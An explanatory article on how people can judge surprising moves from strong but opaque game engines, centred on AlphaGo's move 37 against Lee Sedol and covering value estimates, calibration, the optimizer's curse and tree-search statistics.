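# How people judge unfamiliar moves and strategies from strong but opaque AI systems

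## Why a strong system's strange move is hard to judge

Computer programs now play chess, Go and several other games better than any person, and some of their moves are unfamiliar, meaning that experts would rarely choose or predict them. The programs give no reasons that a player could follow, so anyone who wants to know whether such a move is good has to judge it from other evidence. The same difficulty arises when a system proposes a step in a proof, an engineering design or a course of treatment. The best-known example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles. The move, the 37th of the game, baffled nearly everyone who saw it. AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, won the match by four games to one.

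Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Players count lines from the edge. Stones on the third line secure territory along the side, while stones on the fourth secure less but have more influence over the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, and the opponent can respond by extending along the line underneath. Against a third-line stone, this concedes a thin strip at the edge. Against a fourth-line stone, the strip is one line wider, which Go teaching held was too much to give away, but Move 37 was a shoulder hit of this kind, played on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth.

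David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalled that players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake. His account is in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). Others suspected a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commentating in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move had surprised him. In emeraldemon's Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one poster passed on hearsay that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals had laughed at the move. Another replied that the professional Takemiya had played even higher moves of this sort when building a large centre. A third thought the critics might have to reconsider, since Lee had lost without any obvious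 error.

The people who built AlphaGo were not much better able to judge the move. Marc Lanctot was watching from DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the games to the staff. Baker knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo, but he stopped talking when the move appeared. "Many of us could not explain it," Lanctot writes in an account published by Dharna and colleagues. The staff spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

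The staff could be at a loss because of how the program works. Users of an opaque system can see its outputs but not the reasons for them. AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers tuned by training. One network supplied a policy, which assigns a probability to each available move. Another supplied a value estimate, a prediction of the final result from a given position, which programs usually display as a win probability. According to Silver (2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, training drew first on games between human experts and then on self-play, in which a system plays copies of itself and learns from the results. During a game, a search through possible continuations combined the networks' outputs. DeepMind's engineers could print any of these numbers, but none of them is the kind of reason a Go teacher would give a pupil.

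### Three questions about one move

People discussing AlphaGo's move 37 tend to confuse the questions of whether the move was sound, why AlphaGo chose it, and whether a person should copy it. An answer to one can leave the others open.

A move is sound if it does not worsen the result its player can expect against a stated standard of play. The standard may be a perfect opponent, a strong professional or one particular program, and whether the move is sound can depend on which is chosen. Lee's most famous move of the match, move 78 in the fourth game, turned the game around when AlphaGo was ahead. Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reports that Redmond later went through the position and became convinced that the move "didn't actually work". According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo, a later and stronger program, would have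 kept a comfortable lead after it. If both are right, Lee was losing to best play both before and after move 78, so the move made no difference by that standard, even though it won the game against the version of AlphaGo he faced.

Ground truth would settle such questions. It is an answer or outcome that shows, independently of the system being judged, whether a judgement was right. The final score of a game is ground truth, but there is none for a move in the middle of a full-size game of Go, because nobody has solved the game. Substitutes were slow to appear. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) noted that DeepMind's commentaries, by the professionals Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, came out six months after the match. In December 2019, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* reported that KataGo would have made one other exchange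 first and then played the same move. This is good evidence that move 37 was sound or very nearly so, but it is not ground truth, because KataGo is also an opaque system that learned by self-play, and two programs with similar training may make the same mistake.

Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had searched AlphaGo's files and found that the shoulder hit started as a very unlikely candidate at the edge of the search, then rose to first place as the program analyzed its continuations. This describes how the program calculated its choice, but a player could not apply it to another position. Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, offered something closer to a player's reason on the day of the game. AlphaGo had played a forcing move at move 15, much earlier than professionals would, and in *AlphaGo Don't Care* Kierulf (2016) argued that the shoulder hit made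 the whole sequence work. He may well be right about the board, but his reading doesn't show that the program arrived at the move that way, and a person could find an equally neat story for a move that later turned out to be bad.

Even a move that nobody doubts can be hard to copy. By 2017 Go professionals were trying an early corner invasion that AlphaGo favoured, but they were not clearly winning with it consistently. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) suggested that they perhaps did not know how to follow it up. A move can be sound only for a player who will find the next ten moves. Human play did improve in later years, but a particular borrowed move may still be a poor fit for the player who borrows it.

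Temperament and risk also affect how people judge a strange move. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, studied Diplodocus, a program Meta AI built in 2022 for a version of the game in which players may not talk to each other. As Germany, normally a land power, Diplodocus built fleets and left its western border weak, which works only if France does not attack. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that the opening was extremely effective and that experienced players, himself included, could probably improve their average results by adopting it. He now plays a milder version but not the full opening, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. This seems reasonable, since he cares about consistency as well as his average result.

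### What a winning record covers

The natural reply to these doubts is that AlphaGo won. Before it played Lee, it had already won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil (Silver, 2016). Given this record, a move from AlphaGo is far more likely to be good than the same move from a club player, and an expert who cannot see the point of it should look again.

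It is hard to tell from a game's result how good any single move was, because the result depends on a hundred or so decisions by each side. Silver remembers move 37 as the move that "ended up winning the game". The day after the game, Redmond said he thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, and that AlphaGo built up its advantage after Lee had played a few slack moves. In DeepMind's match log, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed mistakes that Lee made late in the game under time pressure. Lee said he had never felt ahead, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). They all knew who had won but disagreed about which part of the game decided it. A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto after the match that it is generally hard in Go to decide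 which moves are decisive.

AlphaGo's winning record would have been a poor reason to trust its move 79 in the fourth game against Lee, which nobody disputes was a mistake. The program played it in reply to Lee's move 78, three days after move 37. Before that game, AlphaGo had won all eight of its games against professionals in these formal matches. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported an explanation from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that the program's estimate of its chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and collapsed only at move 87.

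Wins can also hide mistakes. A bad move does no visible damage if the opponent misses the reply that would exploit it, or if the program is strong enough to recover the loss later in the game. This happens more often when the program is much stronger than its opponents, so a long run of victories over weaker players is a poor way to find its errors. Even DeepMind's programmers told NPR that they were not good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses.

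### How much surprise should count

Suppose that a program plays 10,000 moves and 50 of them are mistakes. Experts find 200 of the moves surprising, and 20 of those are mistakes. The program's error rate is then 0.5% overall but 10% among the surprising moves.

| | Moves | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising to experts | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Not surprising | 9,800 | 30 | about 0.3% |
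| All moves | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

The program errs once in 200 moves overall but once in ten among the moves that surprise experts, so a spectator who applies the overall rate to a surprising move underestimates the chance of a mistake. Experts are surprised by 40% of the mistakes and fewer than 2% of the sound moves. Surprise is therefore strong evidence of a mistake, since it is about 22 times as likely when the move is a mistake. Yet 180 of the 200 surprising moves, or 90%, are sound, because mistakes are so rare overall that even multiplying their odds by 22 leaves them in the minority.

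If each side makes roughly 100 moves a game, 50 mistakes in 10,000 moves is one mistake every two games. A program could easily make mistakes at that rate and still have a nearly perfect record against people, who make more.

Nobody has measured these rates for AlphaGo, and the 10% only illustrates the reasoning, but human play does show a similar pattern. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves by professionals. It counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to depart from every earlier game in the data. Before strong programs arrived, novel moves scored on average about 0.61 points below other moves on the study's quality index, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. It was therefore sensible for Go players to distrust novelty.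 But they learned that distrust from watching people, and a program that has searched the consequences of a strange move may play it for different reasons than a person would.

In the table, the simple rule of rejecting every surprising move avoids 20 mistakes but also discards 180 sound moves. The rule is worthwhile only if an average mistake does more than nine times as much harm as the benefit an average sound move brings over the expert's own choice. That is probably not the case in a friendly game, but it might be where a single mistake is irreversible.

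A test that helps distinguish mistakes from sound moves does better than either rule. Suppose a test flags 16 of the 20 mistakes and wrongly flags 18 of the 180 sound moves. Nearly half of the 34 flagged moves are mistakes, while about 2.4% of the 166 that pass are mistakes, compared with 10% of all the moves. A careful person should therefore take the result into account, even though the test is far from perfect.

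### Two opposite errors

People may reject a good move because it is strange. If the forum report is accurate, the professionals who laughed at move 37 did this. Poker has a clearer case. Noam Brown led the work on Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, he says strong players had long ignored very large bets because bad players made them for no reason. Libratus made such bets with the right hands in the right situations, and they became popular at high stakes. The experts had correctly noticed that bad players usually made these bets, but they drew too broad a conclusion from it.

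The opposite error is to accept a bad move because the system that played it is strong. By the fourth game in Seoul, spectators had seen several of AlphaGo's odd-looking moves turn out well. AlphaGo then began to make real mistakes, but the commentators could not tell whether these baffling moves were errors or plans that would work later, according to The Verge's report on the game.

In the fifth game, two days later, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 after which a group of its own stones died, and it was never entirely clear whether this was a mistake. Fan (2016), in his commentary *Challenge Match*, called the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, but found that the program's win rate had barely changed. The dead stones proved useful a few moves later, and AlphaGo won. Fan also thought that Lee's unexpected gain had made him complacent and led to his worst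 decision of the game, so the win is weak evidence that the sacrifice was right. In his log, Hassabis wrote that an early move in this game looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. The steady win rate does not settle the question either, because AlphaGo's value estimate had also stayed high for several moves after the real mistake in the fourth game.

People are more likely to discover that they accepted a bad move than that they rejected a good one. A bad move that someone accepts gets played, and a good opponent may expose it, but nobody learns what a rejected move was worth unless another player tries it. Experience alone will therefore tend to correct credulity faster than it corrects excessive caution.

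People can use several kinds of evidence to judge a move, rather than relying only on their trust or distrust of the system that played it. The system provides value estimates and search statistics, and some positions have exact solutions. Human or automated opponents can try to refute the move, experts can review it, and researchers can look inside the network for an explanation. Outside games, people have to rely on proofs, simulators, experiments and patient records in place of a final score like the one in Go.

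## What a value estimate says about a move

When an engine (a program that plays or analyses a board game) proposes an odd move, the first evidence people have is usually the value estimate displayed beside it. The estimate predicts the results of games in which both sides continue in one particular way, which is narrower than a measure of how good the move is.

Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, define the value of a position $s$ under a policy $p$ as the average result of the games that follow if both players choose every later move by that policy:

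$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,z \mid \text{play starts from } s \text{ and both sides follow } p\,]$$

Here $z$ is the final result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all games that could follow. A value of 0.2 is the same as a 60% chance of winning, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The value of a move is the value of the position it leads to.

The usual Go scoring rules exclude ties, so with perfect play every position is either won or lost. A rating of 60% therefore reflects the mistakes that imperfect players will make from that position, along with the network's own errors in evaluating it. Silver and colleagues would have preferred the perfect-play value, but nobody can compute it for Go, so they trained a second network to approximate a position's value when their strongest policy network plays both sides.

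The value network's training data came from 30 million games that the policy network played against itself, with one position taken from each game and paired with the final result. Training adjusted the value network to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and the results. Suppose the network must give the same prediction for 100 positions, and the player to move won from 60 of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average result, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. The network can therefore learn how often positions lead to wins, even though each training position is labeled only with the result of one game.

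Training on only one position per game helped the network judge new positions more accurately. In an earlier attempt, the team trained the network on every position from complete games on an internet Go server. Neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

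The policy network that played those games did not look ahead and was much weaker than the complete program. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, whereas AlphaGo won 99% while giving Pachi four free moves at the start. In a match, AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value estimate and the results of quick simulated games played by an even weaker policy, and a tree search averaged the combined numbers over many continuations. AlphaGo's estimated win rate was therefore not quite a forecast of its own results, though it was good enough for choosing moves.

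### Checking the number against results

A value estimate is calibrated if its predictions come true at the stated rate. The player should win about 60% of the positions that a program rates at 60%. Anyone with enough games can check this by counting, without knowing how the program works.

Calibration is a weak guarantee, however. A program that gave every position the overall average win rate would be calibrated but useless for choosing a move. A program can also be calibrated across a group of positions but wrong about a subgroup. For example, a program might rate 1,000 positions at 60%, of which 50 arose from unfamiliar moves. If the player wins 20 of those 50 and 580 of the other 950, the total is 600 wins and the program looks perfectly calibrated, even though the player won only 40% of the positions that arose from unfamiliar moves.

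A poster in the chess programming thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* distinguished between the win probability for one position that an engine plays out against itself many times and the win probability for a position picked at random from a class with similar features. The first would be more useful for judging a particular move, but measuring it takes an enormous number of games and some artificial way of making them differ, so engine developers measure the second.

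### Win chances, points and pawns

Go programs may display a win probability, an expected score margin (the number of points by which the program predicts a player will win or lose), or both. The two measures can rank moves in opposite orders. Near the end of a game, a safe move might win by two points 99% of the time, while a greedier move wins by eight points on average but only 95% of the time. AlphaGo's training counted every win as +1 whatever its size, so it did not favour the greedier move. A professional who sees the program give up six points may think the move is a mistake, which it is if moves are judged by expected margin.

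In chess, a value estimate must also account for draws. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that AlphaZero (DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo) and early versions of the open-source engine Leela counted a draw as half a win. Their estimate was an expected score, so 50% could mean a certain draw or a position that either side might win. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately. The distinction matters to a player who needs a win or would be happy with a draw.

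Most chess software still displays scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The unit dates from when an engine's score was mostly a count of material, and +1.00 meant an advantage worth about one pawn. Stockfish, the strongest widely used engine, now relies on a neural network whose output is much less closely tied to material. Its developers have redefined the unit so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against a copy of Stockfish, at a time limit of one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

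They keep this definition true by fitting a curve to the results of test games. The latest fit, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), uses about 109 million positions from 2,046,412 games. For a displayed score of $x$ pawns in a typical middlegame, the chance of winning is

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1-x)/0.199}}$$

The chance of losing is $W(-x)$, and draws make up the rest. The chess site Lichess uses a gentler curve based on games between people, quoted in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* This curve gives 50% for an even position, so it is best read as an expected score. The table shows values for both curves.

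| Displayed score | Stockfish wins | Draw | Stockfish loses | Expected score, Stockfish | Expected score, Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | under 0.1% | 54% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 75% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.1% | 96% | 63% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | almost 100% | 68% |

The effect of a half-pawn gain on the chance of winning depends on the starting evaluation. Going from 0.00 to +0.50 adds about seven percentage points to Stockfish's chance of winning, but going from +0.50 to +1.00 adds more than 42. The same half pawn matters much less for people, because they often fail to convert an advantage of this size.

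The scale of Stockfish's scores also changes between versions. The September 2026 fit turned an old score of +0.78 into roughly +1.00 without changing how the engine plays. The previous adjustment, in January, was small, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). An unfamiliar move's scores from two versions of Stockfish are directly comparable only if both versions use the same unit.

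### Best for the engine, bad for the player

Each of these numbers depends on who is assumed to play the rest of the game. Suppose an engine rates move A at 90% and move B at 70%. After move A there is only one good continuation, which the engine always finds but a club player finds three times in ten. If the player wins 90% of games when they find it and 20% when they don't, their chance of winning after move A is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. Move B leads to a simple position from which the same player wins 60% of the time. Move B is therefore the better choice for the player, even though move A is better for the engine.

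People usually continue a game differently from an engine. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared engine moves with human moves on Lichess. Stockfish, looking 15 half-moves ahead, chose the same move as players rated around 1900 in 41% of positions, and the strongest version of Leela did so in 46%. Many of the differences are harmless, since a position often has several good moves. To estimate what a position is worth to people, the researchers grouped human games by engine score and counted how often the player won. This is a sensible way to convert the engine score for a human reader.

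They also trained networks called Maia to predict human moves at chosen levels of skill. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used Maia to test whether the strongest engine is also the best partner for a weak player. Each team paired a strong engine with a copy of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. In the first game, which they called stochastic tag team, a coin toss before every move decided which partner would make it, and the partners could not consult. In the second, an existing chess variant called hand and brain, the strong engine named the type of piece to move and Maia chose the move.

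The opposing team paired Maia with a version of Leela rated about 3050, well above any person. Hamade and colleagues tried three specially built partners against this team. Tree searched ahead using only Maia's move predictions and evaluations. Expector looked two half-moves past its own move, considered every combination of who might play them, and took the move with the best average result. Attuned was Leela after further training on 10,000 games by mixed teams. The figures below are shares of the available points, counting a draw as half a point.

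| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela and Maia | Hand and brain, against Leela and Maia | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55% | about 56% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |

All three were much weaker than Leela on their own, yet their teams beat Leela's team. Weakness alone did not help, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5% in tag team. In the tag-team games, Expector's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of win probability by Leela's evaluation, slightly more than the 1.16 lost by Leela's own moves. But Expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's partner. A reviewer who ranked moves by Leela's estimate would have marked Expector down for choices that helped its team win.

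Part of this gain came from setting traps for the weak opponent. Hamade and colleagues separated this effect from that of helping the partner by testing altered versions of Expector. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57%. The second figure is the better guide to whether someone can follow up a move they did not find themselves, and it is still a clear win over 1,000 or more games.

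The benefit also depended on having an accurate model of the partner. When Maia imitated 1900-rated players, the Expector built for 1100-rated players dropped to 53%, and Tree fell to 41.5%. Hamade and colleagues then tried models of 23 individual Lichess players, pairing each with an Expector based on the nearest general Maia, and the median score was 53.3%. When the partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, whose mistakes are unlike a person's, Expector lost with 44%. The experiments show that the best move for a strong engine can be a poor one for a mixed team, but no people played in these games, so the size of the effect for human players is unknown.

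### Why the highest number tends to be too high

An engine compares many candidate moves and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the recommended move tends to be one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in business decisions, where a project chosen for its high forecast often falls short of it.

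The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options, it would average about 1.54. Each estimate is unbiased, so the apparent gain comes entirely from picking the highest. The effect is weaker when the true values are far apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate anyway. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler replaced some faulty simulation results and found the same pattern.

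Their remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and to pull hardest on the noisiest estimates. If true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and an estimate $x$ has noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the corrected value is

$$m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(x - m)$$

Suppose the true win probabilities of candidate moves have mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.02. A program rates a familiar move at 0.52 with noise of 0.01, and an unfamiliar one at 0.56 with noise of 0.04.

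| | Estimate | Noise | Weight on the estimate | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.0004 / 0.0005 = 0.8 | 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.516 |
| Unfamiliar move | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.0004 / 0.0020 = 0.2 | 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.512 |

The ranking reverses, so the familiar move is the better choice. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, though, the unfamiliar move still has about a 42% chance of being better. It would rank first if its noise were below about 0.033 or if the program had rated it above 0.58.

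Engines display the estimate but not its noise. A user can roughly gauge the noise by checking how much the estimate changes with further search, or whether equivalent positions get different estimates. Errors may also be shared between moves. If the engine overrates the whole position, it probably overrates both moves, and this distorts the comparison between them less than the formula suggests.

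Training already builds some of this correction into a well-trained value network. Squared-error training rewards predictions that match average results, so if positions that look like 0.56 are actually worth 0.512 on average, the network should learn to output about 0.512. It can learn this only from positions that occur often enough in training, so the optimizer's curse is likely to do the most harm among rarer ones.

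### Positions the program has seldom met

A chess fortress is a position in which the side with less material can hold a draw because the opponent has no way in. For example, White may have an extra rook but face a wall of locked pawns that no piece can get past and no sacrifice can open. Black can move the king back and forth, and after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw.

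A strong player can see in seconds that the position is a draw, but an engine may show +5.00. It does so because an extra rook wins almost every ordinary game, and a search through the next twenty moves finds White still a rook ahead at the end of every line. On Stockfish's scale, +5.00 means a practically certain win, but the true expected result is half a point. One warning sign is that the evaluation stays the same as the game continues, when in a really winning position it should rise as the win gets closer.

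An engine that misjudges fortresses can mislead someone judging a strange move slightly earlier in the game, before the fortress exists. White may have a quiet move that wins and a spectacular one that gains a rook but lets Black build a fortress White can't break. If the engine overrates White's chances against the fortress, it will recommend the spectacular move.

Training does little to correct an error like this. If fortresses make up one position in 10,000, and the network predicts a score of 1 where the truth is 0.5, the mistake adds only 0.000025 to its mean squared error. A small improvement on common positions would reduce that error more. In positions unlike those it has seen, the network has to extend patterns that held elsewhere, such as "an extra rook wins", and the displayed number doesn't show that it is doing so.

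Self-play exposes such errors automatically, which is the best reply to this worry. A program that overrates some type of position will steer towards it and get worse results than predicted. Training on those results then lowers the estimate. The program should therefore stop misjudging a fortress that it often reaches, since the game ends in a draw whatever either copy's network predicted. Picking the maximum selects for overestimates, which are also the errors that self-play corrects best. An estimate learned from patient records lacks this safeguard, because the system cannot try its preferred treatment and observe the result.

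This reply is strong for positions the program often reaches, but it has gaps. A program avoids positions it underrates, so it gets few chances to learn that they are good. An overestimate can also survive if refuting it takes a move that neither copy considers. The correction also works only if the value network helps choose moves in the training games. In the AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues described, the policy network alone chose those moves, and the value network learned from the finished games. Leela repeatedly plays training games with its current network and learns from them, so its own overestimates do get tested in play.

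A move can also be unfamiliar to people but common in the program's self-play. AlphaGo favoured the early corner invasion that professionals were struggling to copy in 2017, so it had probably tested that move many times. The noise in its estimate might then be nearer 0.01 than 0.04. With noise of 0.01, the unfamiliar move's rating of 0.56 in the worked example would fall to 0.548 after correction, still well above the familiar move's 0.516.

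## What search statistics add

A value network estimates how good a position is without trying out any moves. Strong engines usually add a tree search, which explores possible continuations and combines the value estimates for the positions it reaches. The search records how often it explored each move, the average value it found for that move, and the line of play in which both sides make the best moves it found. With this record, an analyst can tell an estimate based on thousands of continuations from one based on two or three.

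### The search, step by step

The search starts from the current position and builds a tree in which every branch is a move. For each move, the program stores a prior (the probability the policy network gives the move before any search), a visit count and an average value. Silver and colleagues divide each simulation (one pass through AlphaGo's tree) into four steps.

1. Selection: the program starts at the current position and follows the most promising move at each turn until it reaches the edge of the tree.
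2. Expansion: it adds a new position to the tree, and the policy network assigns a prior to every legal move there.
3. Evaluation: it estimates who is likely to win from the position it has reached.
4. Backup: it goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count and works the new evaluation into each average. A good result for one player is a bad one for the other, so the evaluation changes sign at every turn.

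In the selection step, the most promising move is the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average of the evaluations found so far after move $a$, from the point of view of the player choosing it. $P(a)$ is the move's prior, $n(a)$ is its visit count, and $N$ is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant $c$ sets how much the program explores. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the program visits the move and slowly grows while it visits others. The search therefore depends mainly on the priors at first and on the averages later.

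When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average rating, because an average over a few visits may be high by chance. If the two moves differ, the program extends the search. It also keeps the part of the tree that follows from the moves actually played, so it can reuse its earlier analysis when it reaches a position it expected.

In 2016, AlphaGo's priors came from a network trained to predict human moves. The team had a stronger policy network, improved by self-play, but the search worked better with the human-trained one. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a more varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best move. Half of each evaluation came from quick simulated games called rollouts. The rollout policy was much faster than the human-trained network, taking 2 microseconds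 to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds, but it matched expert moves only 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the network.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games and no rollouts but kept almost the same selection rule. A single network learned to predict the winner of each self-play game, which gave the values, and how the search would divide its visits among the moves, which gave the priors. During training, the team mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the program would not ignore moves it had never rated highly.

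### How an unlikely move overtakes a likely one

Suppose results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and $c$ is 5, as in the published AlphaGo. An unfamiliar move has a prior of 0.0001 and a starting average of 0, because the search has not tried it yet. Its best rival has a prior of 0.3 and an average of 0.03, and receives about 60% of the simulations. The rival's average plus its bonus stays near 0.05.

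Before its first visit, the unfamiliar move's total is 5 × 0.0001 × √N, or 0.0005√N. This reaches 0.05 when √N is 100, so the program first tries the move after about 10,000 simulations. That visit halves the bonus to 0.025. If the first evaluation is 0.02, the total drops to 0.045, and the program doesn't try the move again until 14,400 simulations. The second visit finds a good continuation worth 0.10.

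| Simulations so far | Visits to unfamiliar move | Its average | Its bonus | Its total | Visits to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 (starting value) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 6,000 |
| 10,001 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 6,000 |
| 14,400 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 8,640 |
| 14,401 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 8,640 |
| 14,499 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 8,640 |
| 23,040 | 8,641 | 0.10 | almost 0 | 0.100 | 8,640 |

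From then on, the unfamiliar move's total is about twice its rival's, so it receives almost every simulation. If its average holds at 0.10, it becomes the most visited move at about 23,000 simulations. At 20,000, it would have a higher average than its rival but fewer visits. AlphaGo searched for longer when the two measures disagreed in this way.

An analyst would read the four statistics in the final row together. The prior of 0.01% shows that the policy network assigned the move almost no probability. The visit count shows that the search examined it at length anyway, so the average no longer depends on one or two evaluations. An average of 0.10, compared with 0.03, means a 55% chance of winning rather than 51.5%. The principal variation (the line of play the search rates best for both sides) shows which replies that advantage depends on, and these are the moves to check. The unfamiliar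 move already had the higher average at 14,401 simulations, but that was very weak evidence because it came from only two visits.

If the first evaluation had been −0.10 rather than 0.02, the move would have needed a bonus of 0.15 to get a second visit, and the bonus reaches that level only after 360,000 simulations. One low evaluation from the network can therefore keep the program from revisiting a good move for most of a search. A low visit count may mean that the program examined the move and found it bad, or that it barely examined it.

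The principal variation is also a less reliable forecast than it appears. In the commentary on game five, Fan shows a line from AlphaGo with a quiet extension where nearly every commentator had expected a sharper reply. He adds that AlphaGo might have switched to the sharper move if the position had arisen. In an informal game against Fan, reproduced by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo's principal variation predicted one reply and Fan played another, though he later said he preferred the predicted move.

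### What "1 in 10,000" means

DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had given move 37 a prior probability of about 1 in 10,000, which was its estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move. Many retellings wrongly present this as the program's estimate of its chance of winning, or as the odds that the move would work. AlphaGo's designers had set it to resign when even its best move had less than a 10% chance of winning, so it would have resigned if it had given its chosen move a 0.01% chance.

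The published policy network was trained on about 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an internet server, and the version used in Seoul was larger but similar. A prior of 1 in 10,000 is a prediction that such players would choose about one of every 10,000 moves rated this way. A professional who liked building in the centre might have chosen the shoulder hit more often.

AlphaGo's selection rule counts a low prior against a move, so it is also a misreading to say that AlphaGo chose the move because people would not. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) points out that the move needed a very high average value to overcome its prior. This fits what the programmer told Redmond about a candidate that began at the edge of the search and rose as the analysis continued. Bailey attributes the high value to the value network, reasoning that the rollouts imitated human play. That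 goes a little too far, because the rollouts began after the shoulder hit was on the board, and a policy that would never choose the move could still win from the resulting position.

Bailey also asks whether the search might have missed the move, since it isn't guaranteed to try every legal move. The bonus for a neglected move grows without limit, so the search would eventually try it, but time may run out first. This is a small obstacle at the start of a search during a match. AlphaGo ran about 1,000 rollouts a second on each processor thread, and even its single-machine version used 40 threads, so 10,000 simulations would take roughly a quarter of a second. In training, AlphaGo Zero used only 1,600 simulations a move, after which the bonus in the worked example is just 0.02. Without added noise, the search would not have tried the move in training games.

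The clearest published evaluation of the move by a current engine is still KataGo's near-agreement, which AI Sensei reported in 2019. KataGo's prior for the move would not be comparable with AlphaGo's, because KataGo learned from self-play. Its prior reflects what its own search tends to choose, so it may be high even for a move that surprises professionals.

### Move 78

Three days later, Lee Sedol played a move with a similar prior against AlphaGo, and it won him the game. Gu Li called the move, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones, divine. On the day of the game, a poster in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, begun by apetresc (2016), reported that the American Go Association's professional commentators could not make the wedge work if AlphaGo, playing Black, answered correctly. Later in the thread, Solomon, a strong amateur, gave the correct answer as L10,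 an immediate threat to capture the wedging stone. It would have left Lee worse off than AlphaGo's actual reply at K10.

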